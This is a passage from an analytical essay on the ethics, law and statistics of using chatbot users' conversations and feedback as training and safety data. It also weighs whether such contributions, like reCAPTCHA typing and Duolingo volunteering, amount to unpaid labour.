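Anthropic applied its 2025 change only to new and resumed chats, so old conversations are unaffected unless users resume them. Since the company may use the entire related conversation, asking one more question in an old chat probably brings all of its earlier messages under the new terms.

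WildChat's terms were clearer. Its researchers offered free access to ChatGPT to visitors who first agreed that the team could collect and share their conversations. The team gathered about a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024. The site existed for this exchange, and visitors who refused lost access to only one free chatbot. The team removed personal details with software, which can miss the same kinds of clue as OpenAI's filter. Consent to publication is also nearly impossible to withdraw, because other people may already have copies. The offer attracted people who wanted free access more than privacy, so their conversations may not be representative of other people's.

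### European and American law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a legal basis for every use of personal data. Google lists four for Gemini. It relies on its contract with the user to process data when answering requests, and on "legitimate interests", its own and its users', to train models. It processes some data because the law obliges it to, for example when a government makes a valid request for information. It asks for consent in a few cases, such as using people's audio and live video to improve its services.

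If a company relies on consent, users must agree beforehand and can withdraw their consent at any time. It needs no prior agreement if it relies on legitimate interests, although people have a right to object. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted that legitimate interests can justify developing an AI model if the company passes three tests. The company must have a lawful and clearly stated interest. It must need the data, meaning that no less intrusive method would work as well. Its interest must also not be outweighed by people's rights, which depends partly on what they could reasonably expect.

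The first test is probably the easiest to pass for chatbot feedback. The second is harder to pass when a company collects a whole conversation but needs only the last exchange. The third is difficult to pass if users don't know that contractors may read what they write. Wheeler notes that Anthropic's policy cites a legitimate interest in AI having "a positive impact on society". That aim is broad enough to justify collecting almost anything, so it does little to show that the company needs a particular chat.

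Information about health, religion or sex life has stronger protection. To use it, a company needs explicit consent or one of a short list of exceptions, and legitimate interests alone aren't enough. People tell chatbots about all three, often during conversations about something else.

In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The ruling was preliminary and concerned posts anyone could read, so it offers weak support for training on private chats.

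The EU's highest court was stricter about the duty to inform. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), an EU body had collected comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors and sent them to a consultancy with the names removed. The court held that the body's duty to inform people arose when it collected the comments, whether or not the consultancy could identify anyone. Constantin concludes that OpenAI had to tell users about the recipients of their chats when it collected the chats, even if no contractor could work out who wrote a prompt. The case arose under the separate rules for EU institutions, but these closely follow the GDPR, so the inference is reasonable.

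Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million, €9 million of it for processing data without an adequate legal basis. It also ordered the company to run six months of public information advertising on television and radio. OpenAI challenged the fine in court, so it is safer to treat the decision as one regulator's view than as settled law.

The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2021 it accused Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, of misleading users about facial recognition and keeping their photos after they deactivated their accounts. Under the settlement, Everalbum had to delete the photos and the models it had built from them. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over charges that it had kept children's Alexa recordings and failed to honour parents' requests to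 delete them. In 2024 FTC staff warned AI companies that quietly changing their terms to permit new uses of data could be unfair or deceptive.

American users' protection therefore depends heavily on what a company has promised. A company that openly trains on everything runs less risk than one that promises to limit its training and then doesn't. But an order to delete a model goes further than any withdrawal the three companies offer their users.

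### People who never opened the app

Conversations also contain information about people who never accepted the terms. When Claude scripted messages for users to send to romantic partners, the partners' words and habits became part of the log. Removing the user's ID from such a chat hides the user's identity but leaves the information about other people in the text.

Google relies on legitimate interests when it processes information about other people, for example to summarise an email from a named contact. It asks users to get permission before they record anyone in a live chat. But Gemini can also start by accident when it hears something like "Hey Google", in which case no user has asked for permission. If Keep activity is on, Google uses transcripts of these recordings to reduce later mistakes, and the people recorded may never find out.

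The GDPR normally requires a company to inform people when it gets their data from somebody else, unless this would take disproportionate effort. A chatbot company has no practical way to contact someone whom a user mentions only as "my brother-in-law". According to Wheeler, Anthropic has a separate privacy policy for non-users, but people who don't know that a user has mentioned them have no reason to look for it.

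A developer could exclude conversations that are mainly about someone else's private life. This makes sense for general training, where millions of other conversations are available, but would be a mistake in safety research, because harm to absent people appears only in conversations about them. Sharma and colleagues used an AI classifier to study the problem without having people read every conversation. This seems a fair compromise between protecting the privacy of the people mentioned and protecting them from harm by the user's chatbot.

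### The conversations that go missing

OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on business customers' data by default. OpenAI lets organisations choose, for each project, whether to share feedback, evaluation data or ordinary inputs and outputs. A company that holds its own customers' confidential information has good reason not to share this data.

Excluding these accounts protects them, but it also removes many of the uses in which a mistake would do the most harm. Suppose that of a million conversations, 600,000 come from consumers and 400,000 from businesses, where agents handle money, records and software. Suppose also that serious faults occur in 1 of every 10,000 consumer conversations and 5 of every 10,000 business ones, and that 70% of the consumer conversations are available to the developer.

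| | Conversations | Serious faults | Faults the developer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | 600,000 | 60 | 42 |
| Business | 400,000 | 200 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 260 | 42 |

The developer can see at most 16% of the faults. It would estimate the fault rate at 1 in 10,000, when the true rate across all use is 2.6 in 10,000. Collecting ten times as many consumer chats would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it.

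Consumers who allow training probably differ from those who refuse. A doctor or lawyer with a duty of confidentiality has a strong reason to opt out, and so does anyone with an embarrassing problem. Suppose 20% of consumer chats concern health, law or money trouble, and users share 40% of these but 80% of the rest. Sensitive topics then make up 11% of the shared chats. Reweighting by topic is harder than with ratings, because the developer doesn't know how common these topics are among the chats people refused to share.

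Ratings also distort the data, because a conversation that a user rates is included even if that user has opted out. If 300,000 of a million conversations belong to people who opted out, and they give ratings as often as the developers who used Google's coding assistant, about 5,700 of those conversations would enter the data. The AI developer would see these users only when they were pleased or annoyed enough to click the feedback button.

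Companies sometimes use data from their own staff instead of from customers. Anthropic, for example, tested its permission classifier on actions that had gone beyond what its employees wanted. Staff can agree to closer study, but feedback from an AI company's programmers is a poor substitute for feedback from people in other jobs, such as hospital administrators.

### Separate questions for separate uses

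*How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, argues that people should always be able to opt out of training. A single switch is a crude way to offer this, because someone may be happy to let a program learn from their chats but unwilling to let a stranger read them. Google already asks separately about audio and live video, and a developer could also ask separately about human reading. It would still have plenty to read even if few users agreed. Cox puts ChatGPT's users at more than 900 million, so if one in a thousand agreed, reviewers could draw on 900,000 people. They would be an unusual group, so the developer would need to compare their requests with everyone else's before trusting the results.

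The feedback button needs its own consent question. It could show the user the text it is about to send, include only the request and the rated answer by default, and let the user add earlier messages. Some complaints would then arrive without enough context to judge, but that is a small loss compared with taking a whole conversation from someone who has opted out of training.

A company can't make all safety monitoring optional, because anyone planning an attack would refuse it. Some attacks also become visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one works. Calling monitoring consensual when users can't refuse it would be misleading, but the company can tell them about it and limit it strictly.

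Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes an example of such limits. From June 2026 the company kept business customers' prompts and outputs from its strongest models for 30 days, including those of many organisations whose data it had not previously retained. By default no employee could read them, but a small group of approved reviewers could open flagged material, and a log they couldn't alter recorded every access.

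Business customers still objected. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models, and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt them. Within three months Anthropic announced a system that keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls, and let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without retention until the system was ready. OpenAI had previewed a similar approach in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), that system would send OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the underlying prompts or responses.

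Consumers have had no such success, perhaps because each one is worth little to the company. If Anthropic's systems flag a consumer's chat as a violation, Anthropic may keep the chat for up to two years and its classification scores for up to seven. It may also train safety models on flagged chats, whatever the user's setting. A novelist whose murder scene is flagged cannot refuse. Anthropic could log access to consumer chats as it does for business data, and it could ask users before training on flagged chats that a reviewer had found harmless.

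Customer-controlled storage might also recover some of the missing labels. A hospital could count how often its staff reject an agent's plans for each type of task and send the developer only the totals. Small counts can still identify people, so the hospital would have to withhold the total for any category with only a handful of cases. The totals would show where the agent fails but not why, so the hospital could then release a few cases with patients' details removed.

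To allow withdrawal, a developer could give each contribution a random receipt number for the user to keep. The user could later request deletion with that number, so the developer wouldn't need to store the contribution under a name. People would lose their receipts, and anyone who stole one could delete the data. Deletion also wouldn't remove a chat from a model already trained on it. To make withdrawal meaningful, the developer would have to wait before training and tell users how long they had, which would make the labels older by the time they were used.

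## Whether contributors are doing work, and what they are owed

Von Ahn and colleagues estimated that in 2008 people around the world were typing more than 100 million CAPTCHAs a day. At about 13 seconds each, that is roughly 360,000 hours a day, equal to 45,000 people working eight-hour shifts. This could be seen as unpaid work.

Most of the time people spent on reCAPTCHA went to keeping spam out. The burden of a by-product label is only the time it adds to the host task. reCAPTCHA's second word added about zero time on average, but in countries where English isn't the main language it added 2.4 seconds, or 67,000 hours for every 100 million tests.

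The typing can also be valued by what it would have cost to hire typists instead. The 1,500 typists who could have replaced reCAPTCHA's visitors would have worked about 60,000 hours a week, at a weekly cost of $435,000 if they earned the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. The visitors solved about 76 million tests a week, so each test saved about 0.6 cents. Someone who solved one test every day for a year did about $2 worth of unpaid typing.

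### The $6.1 billion estimate

In *Dazed & Confused*, Searles, Prapty and Tsudik (2023) gave a much larger estimate of 819 million hours spent on reCAPTCHA since 2009, worth $6.1 billion in "free wages".

| | Typed words, 2009–2014 | Checkbox and pictures, 2014–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 183 billion | 329 billion |
| Average time | 9.8 seconds | 3.53 seconds |
| Total time | 497 million hours | 322 million hours |
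| Value at $7.50 an hour | $3.7 billion | $2.4 billion |

The number of tests is a guess based on a 2010 report that reCAPTCHA had 100 million daily users. It assumes that this number never changed and that each user took one test a day. The true total may well be higher. The 3.53-second figure comes from people at one Californian university, mostly young students on a fast network. They needed about 10 seconds for a picture test, while paid participants in an earlier study needed 14 to 26 seconds.

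The wage has the opposite effect, because most of the world earns less than the US federal minimum of $7.25 an hour. In 2010, hired CAPTCHA solvers often earned 50 to 75 cents per thousand tests. At that rate, the same tests would have cost about $250 million to $380 million in wages.

A bigger problem is that the estimate counts every hour as labour. In the students' data, about 80% of the newer tests ended with a click on the checkbox, which labels no picture. Those clicks account for about 135 million of the 819 million hours. People spent the remaining hours on tests that could produce labels, but the estimate doesn't subtract the time they would have spent on another CAPTCHA.

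Searles and colleagues argue that reCAPTCHA no longer provides any security, since programs can pass it, and that its true purpose is to collect free labels and tracking data. If they are right, nobody needed the host task and all of the time spent on it was added time. Their claim goes too far, because a test that programs can pass still makes an attack more expensive, and a company may keep a weak test without a hidden motive. But the argument does identify a real danger in such schemes, which is that once the labels become valuable, the company has a reason to keep a test that no longer protects anyone.

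Their figures for what Google gained are weaker. They value the tracking cookies at $888 billion by counting a new cookie, worth $2.70, for each of the 329 billion newer tests, but a returning visitor often still has the same cookie. With one cookie for each of the 100 million users, the total would be $270 million.

### *Rojas-Lozano v. Google*

In August 2014 Gabriela Rojas-Lozano, of Massachusetts, had to type two words to sign up for a Gmail account. She sued Google the following January and proposed to represent other users in a class action. She argued that only one of the words served a security purpose. Google used the other to transcribe text for paying customers such as the *New York Times*, and for Google Books and Google Maps, where it earned money from advertisements. Google didn't tell users this, so in her view it was extracting free labour from them. She asked for damages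 and restitution.

*Rojas-Lozano v. Google, Inc.* moved to California under Gmail's terms of service. Magistrate Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley (2016) dismissed the whole case there and refused to let the plaintiff amend her complaint. California law also applied under the terms, so the claim under Massachusetts law failed.

Under California's consumer law, Rojas-Lozano had to show that the missing information would have mattered to her. She hadn't said what the screen told her, or that she would have given up the account had she known about the transcription. At the hearing, her lawyer admitted he had never asked her. Corley wrote that it "defies common sense" to think she would have refused. The law also applied only to goods and services, and Corley decided reCAPTCHA was neither.

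Rojas-Lozano also had to show a loss, and "Google's profit is not Plaintiff's damage." Corley saw no reason a consumer would expect to be paid for a few seconds of typing, and cited a 1946 Supreme Court decision allowing even employers to disregard a few seconds or minutes of work beyond scheduled hours.

The claim closest to one for unpaid work was that Google had violated a public policy "that people should be paid for work they perform". Corley found no California law that broad. The wage cases Rojas-Lozano cited concerned employees, and she had never worked for Google. She had also received a free email account, and the transcriptions had made Google's free maps and books more useful. Her claim for restitution failed because Google had done nothing unlawful to obtain the benefit.

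The ruling depends on how little Google asked for, and it doesn't settle what a company would owe for an hour of someone's time. Employees can be owed pay for even a few minutes. Google's lawyers had cited a case in which a Starbucks worker lost a claim to be paid for about four minutes spent closing the shop after a shift, but in 2018 the California Supreme Court sided with the worker.

### A fair exchange, or unpaid labour

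Many people would say that Rojas-Lozano got a good deal. In *Google Can Derive Undisclosed Economic Benefits From CAPTCHAs* (2016), a post on his blog, Eric Goldman comments that two parties rarely gain equally from an exchange, and that a court shouldn't step in just because one gains more. The small sums support this, since working out who was owed $2 a year and paying them would probably cost more than $2 each.

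This defence works best for Gmail. Ticketmaster also used reCAPTCHA, and its customers pay for their tickets, so a free email account can't have been their reward. Someone who pays for a personal chatbot subscription is in a similar position if the company trains on their conversations. People also can't weigh up an exchange they don't know about. Rojas-Lozano might have been happy to type the second word and still been entitled to know what it was for.

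The opposite view is that users are unpaid workers. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) draws on research that traces much of the value of AI products to "data labor". Companies get this data by trading services for it in billions of small exchanges, and they have far more bargaining power than the user in each one. Each exchange is too small to be worth negotiating, so the company sets the terms. Labour law exists partly to correct the same kind of imbalance between employers and workers.

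A user who tells a chatbot "that's wrong" wants a better answer, and would type the same words even if nobody kept them. If an accountant does this at the office, the accounting firm is already paying for that time, so it seems odd to say that the accountant is also working for the chatbot's developer. The imbalance of power between users and developers is real, but wages are only one possible remedy for it.

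### Paying for data, and bargaining over it

Arrieta Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2017), in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, want a proper market for users' contributions. They argue that companies treat data as capital they created by watching people, which hides the users' part and gives users little reason to provide better data. It also spreads the gains unequally and makes people more afraid of automation. The dominant companies benefit from getting data free, and as its main buyers they can keep the price low. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues therefore look to competition, regulation and a "data labor movement" to counter these companies' power. Two of them, Lanier and Weyl, suggest in an article for the Brookings Institution that paid data work could give people income and a source of meaning if their old occupations disappear.

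Income from everyday feedback would be tiny. If OpenAI divided $1 billion a year equally among ChatGPT's 900 million users, each would get about $1.10. If it paid for each rating instead, people running programs that rate thousands of answers a day would have the most to gain.

Bargaining over terms looks more promising than bargaining over payment. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes several such agreements. Under the Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract, studios can't use AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay, and can't make writers use AI. Screen actors negotiated rules on consent and compensation for digital copies of themselves. In Spain, companies must tell workers' representatives about the rules behind algorithms that affect their working conditions. Chatbot users could ask for limits on who reads their conversations, or for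 a say before a company uses old labels for a new purpose.

The studios couldn't easily replace the writers and actors, but if a million chatbot users withheld their feedback, the developer would still have hundreds of millions of other users. Small groups with rare knowledge have more leverage. If a country's pharmacists stopped reporting wrong doses, a developer would have trouble finding substitutes, and pharmacists already have professional associations that could negotiate for them. Programmers whose edits train a coding model could bargain through their employers, who choose the software and pay for it.

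### When payment backfires

Another argument is that payment makes the labels worse. Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, cite a 1973 experiment with preschool children who already enjoyed drawing. Some were promised a reward for drawing, some got one as a surprise, and some got nothing. Afterwards, the children promised a reward spent much less of their free time drawing than the others. Judges also rated their pictures slightly lower.

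One explanation is that people who are paid for something start to believe they do it for the money. Another is that payment makes a free choice feel like an obligation. Santy and colleagues think this has happened on paid labelling platforms. As people lose interest, the platforms add more rewards and controls, the workers look for faster ways to finish, and some hand the task to an AI. Wikipedia and Reddit get good contributions without paying for them. Santy and colleagues conclude that data is best when people produce it while doing something they care about, which is close to the idea of a by-product label.

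reCAPTCHA offers a little support for this. Von Ahn and colleagues report that users typically complained less after a site switched to it, partly because some liked helping to digitise books. Their evidence for people's reasons was a search of blog posts, though, and bloggers who praise a CAPTCHA are not typical users.

The drawing experiment applies only to activities people already enjoy, and few people rate chatbot answers for pleasure. Santy and colleagues also cite several studies in which higher pay led to more effort and better work. Even if payment did make labels worse, that would give the developer a reason not to pay, but it wouldn't determine what the developer owes. A company still owes a worker for an hour of tedious work, even if the worker would enjoy it more unpaid.

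The surprise reward in the experiment did no harm, which suggests a compromise. A developer could thank people afterwards, or tell them which fault they helped to fix, without offering to pay for each label.

### What happened at Duolingo

Von Ahn's next company, Duolingo, tried both unpaid and paid contributions. He founded the free language-learning app with Severin Hacker in 2011, and it originally made money by selling translations that its users produced in return for free lessons. Von Ahn told Rouvalis (2015), in *An app that aims to break down the barriers to English*, that learning English by traditional methods cost about $1,000 in Guatemala, where he grew up, so the exchange looked generous.

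Duolingo's translation service failed as a business. It needed a large sales force, and von Ahn called the pricing "a race to the bottom", in which Duolingo would offer 3 cents a word, a rival would offer 2, and Duolingo would have to go down to 1.5. If five learners had to translate a sentence before Duolingo could trust the result, 1.5 cents a word came to only 0.3 cents a word per learner. Duolingo stopped selling translations and later earned its money from advertisements, subscriptions and an English test.

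Volunteers who built whole Duolingo courses gave much more. From 2013, more than 1,000 of them helped create dozens of courses, including Navajo, Hawaiian, Welsh and Irish. Duolingo ended the volunteer programme in March 2021, according to Fandom, a wiki site. Duolingo said it would pay for all course content from then on, invited the volunteers to apply for part-time paid work, and set up a $4 million fund for them to share.

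That is less than $4,000 each on average, for contributions that sometimes lasted years. Carnegie Mellon University puts the company's 2020 revenue at more than $160 million, so the fund was at most 2.5% of that, though still more than the volunteers had been promised.

Duolingo gave two reasons for the change. It now made money from the courses, so relying on volunteers no longer felt fair. It had also introduced strict deadlines and templates, which it said it couldn't impose on people contributing out of passion. The second reason is a useful test for AI feedback. Users who correct answers when they feel like it are helping out, but they are doing a job once the developer gives them a quota, a deadline and a form to fill in.

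Being paid didn't guarantee that the work would last. In an April 2025 memo that Willison (2025) quoted, von Ahn said Duolingo would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could do. A month later, as Ivanova (2025) reported in *Duolingo CEO walks back AI-first comments*, he said he did not see AI replacing what Duolingo's employees do. That reassurance did not cover contractors, who are not employees.

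### The jobs that by-product labels might replace

Paid labelling jobs range from very bad to quite good. Santy and colleagues contrast platforms such as Mechanical Turk, where people do tasks lasting a few seconds for low pay, with freelance sites, where specialists take on projects lasting days or weeks and earn more.

Paying people by the task makes it easy to underpay them without noticing, and a commercial buyer may never check how long the tasks take. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023) paid 30 cents for one task and 75 cents for a longer one. When the researchers looked at how long people had taken, they found that both rates came to about $4 an hour, and they doubled everyone's pay.

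The worst jobs involve disturbing material. In January 2023 *Time* magazine reported that workers in Kenya had labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help OpenAI build a safety filter, and taken home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. Some said the work had traumatised them.

As models have improved, developers have come to need experts who can find subtler mistakes, though they still hire contractors to read ordinary conversations.

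By-product labels compete mainly with paid work on routine comparisons, where any careful reader can say which of two answers is better. These jobs often pay poorly, but some people depend on them, and AI judges threaten them too. The better-paid expert jobs are safer, because most users can't do them. By-product labels also wouldn't eliminate the work that harms workers most. A user can report an abusive image, but somebody may still have to look at it to confirm the report. A large number of user reports could create more jobs of this kind.

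reCAPTCHA probably didn't replace paid jobs, good or bad. Von Ahn and colleagues note that human transcription was so expensive that people paid for it only when a document was extremely important, so most of the old newspapers that reCAPTCHA's users transcribed would have stayed untranscribed. Much everyday feedback on AI may not replace paid work either, since no developer would pay people to judge millions of requests for recipes.

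The added burden can move from paid workers to users, and it falls on some users more than others. People who failed a reCAPTCHA and tried again within 30 seconds passed 89.9% of the time, compared with 96.1% overall, so the test caused longer delays for people who already found it hard. An extra question in a chatbot would probably take longest for people who read slowly or use a screen reader.

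### What a designer should check

A designer can start by measuring the time added per person and multiplying it by the number of people. A three-second question shown to 100 million users a day takes up 83,000 hours daily. Showing it to one user in 100 takes 833 hours and still brings in up to a million answers, which is more than enough for most purposes. The designer should also look at the slowest users, since the average added time can be zero even when some people are slowed down.

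What a developer owes depends on who benefits and whether contributors can refuse. A user who corrects an answer benefits at once, but a ticket buyer who has to type a second CAPTCHA word is mostly helping someone else. When a labeling task is compulsory and mainly for others' benefit, the developer should at least state its purpose and let people continue just as quickly without doing it.

| Request | Added time | Can people refuse? | What the developer owes |
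|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from corrections in a chat | None | Only if there is a setting for it | Disclosure and a real choice |
| An optional rating | A few seconds | Yes | The same, and a clear purpose |
| An extra word in a compulsory test | About zero for some, seconds for others | No | Disclosure and an alternative test |
| An hour of reviewing with set instructions | An hour | Yes | Hourly pay, based on measured time |
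| Sorting violent or abusive material | Minutes or hours | They must be able to | Good pay, warnings, support and the right to stop |

Work of the last kind should never be part of a host task. Someone who opens a chatbot to plan a holiday hasn't agreed to look at a violent image, even for a second, and paying them afterwards wouldn't undo the exposure.

Some people would make an exception for oversight that protects the public. We expect people to report a gas leak without being paid, and courts compel citizens to serve on juries for a small allowance. A warning that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice seems similar, because it may protect strangers. But an AI company may also use it to improve a product it sells, whereas a court serves the public and is accountable to it. The company would have a better claim to free help if it shared confirmed faults with regulators and competitors,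 so that the warning also protected people who use other chatbots.

A public purpose can justify asking people for a few seconds of unpaid feedback, but not hiding what the feedback is for. It is also a poor reason to leave longer work unpaid. Someone who spends an afternoon checking whether an agent's actions were dangerous needs to stay careful until the last case, and a developer who relies on that care should pay for it.
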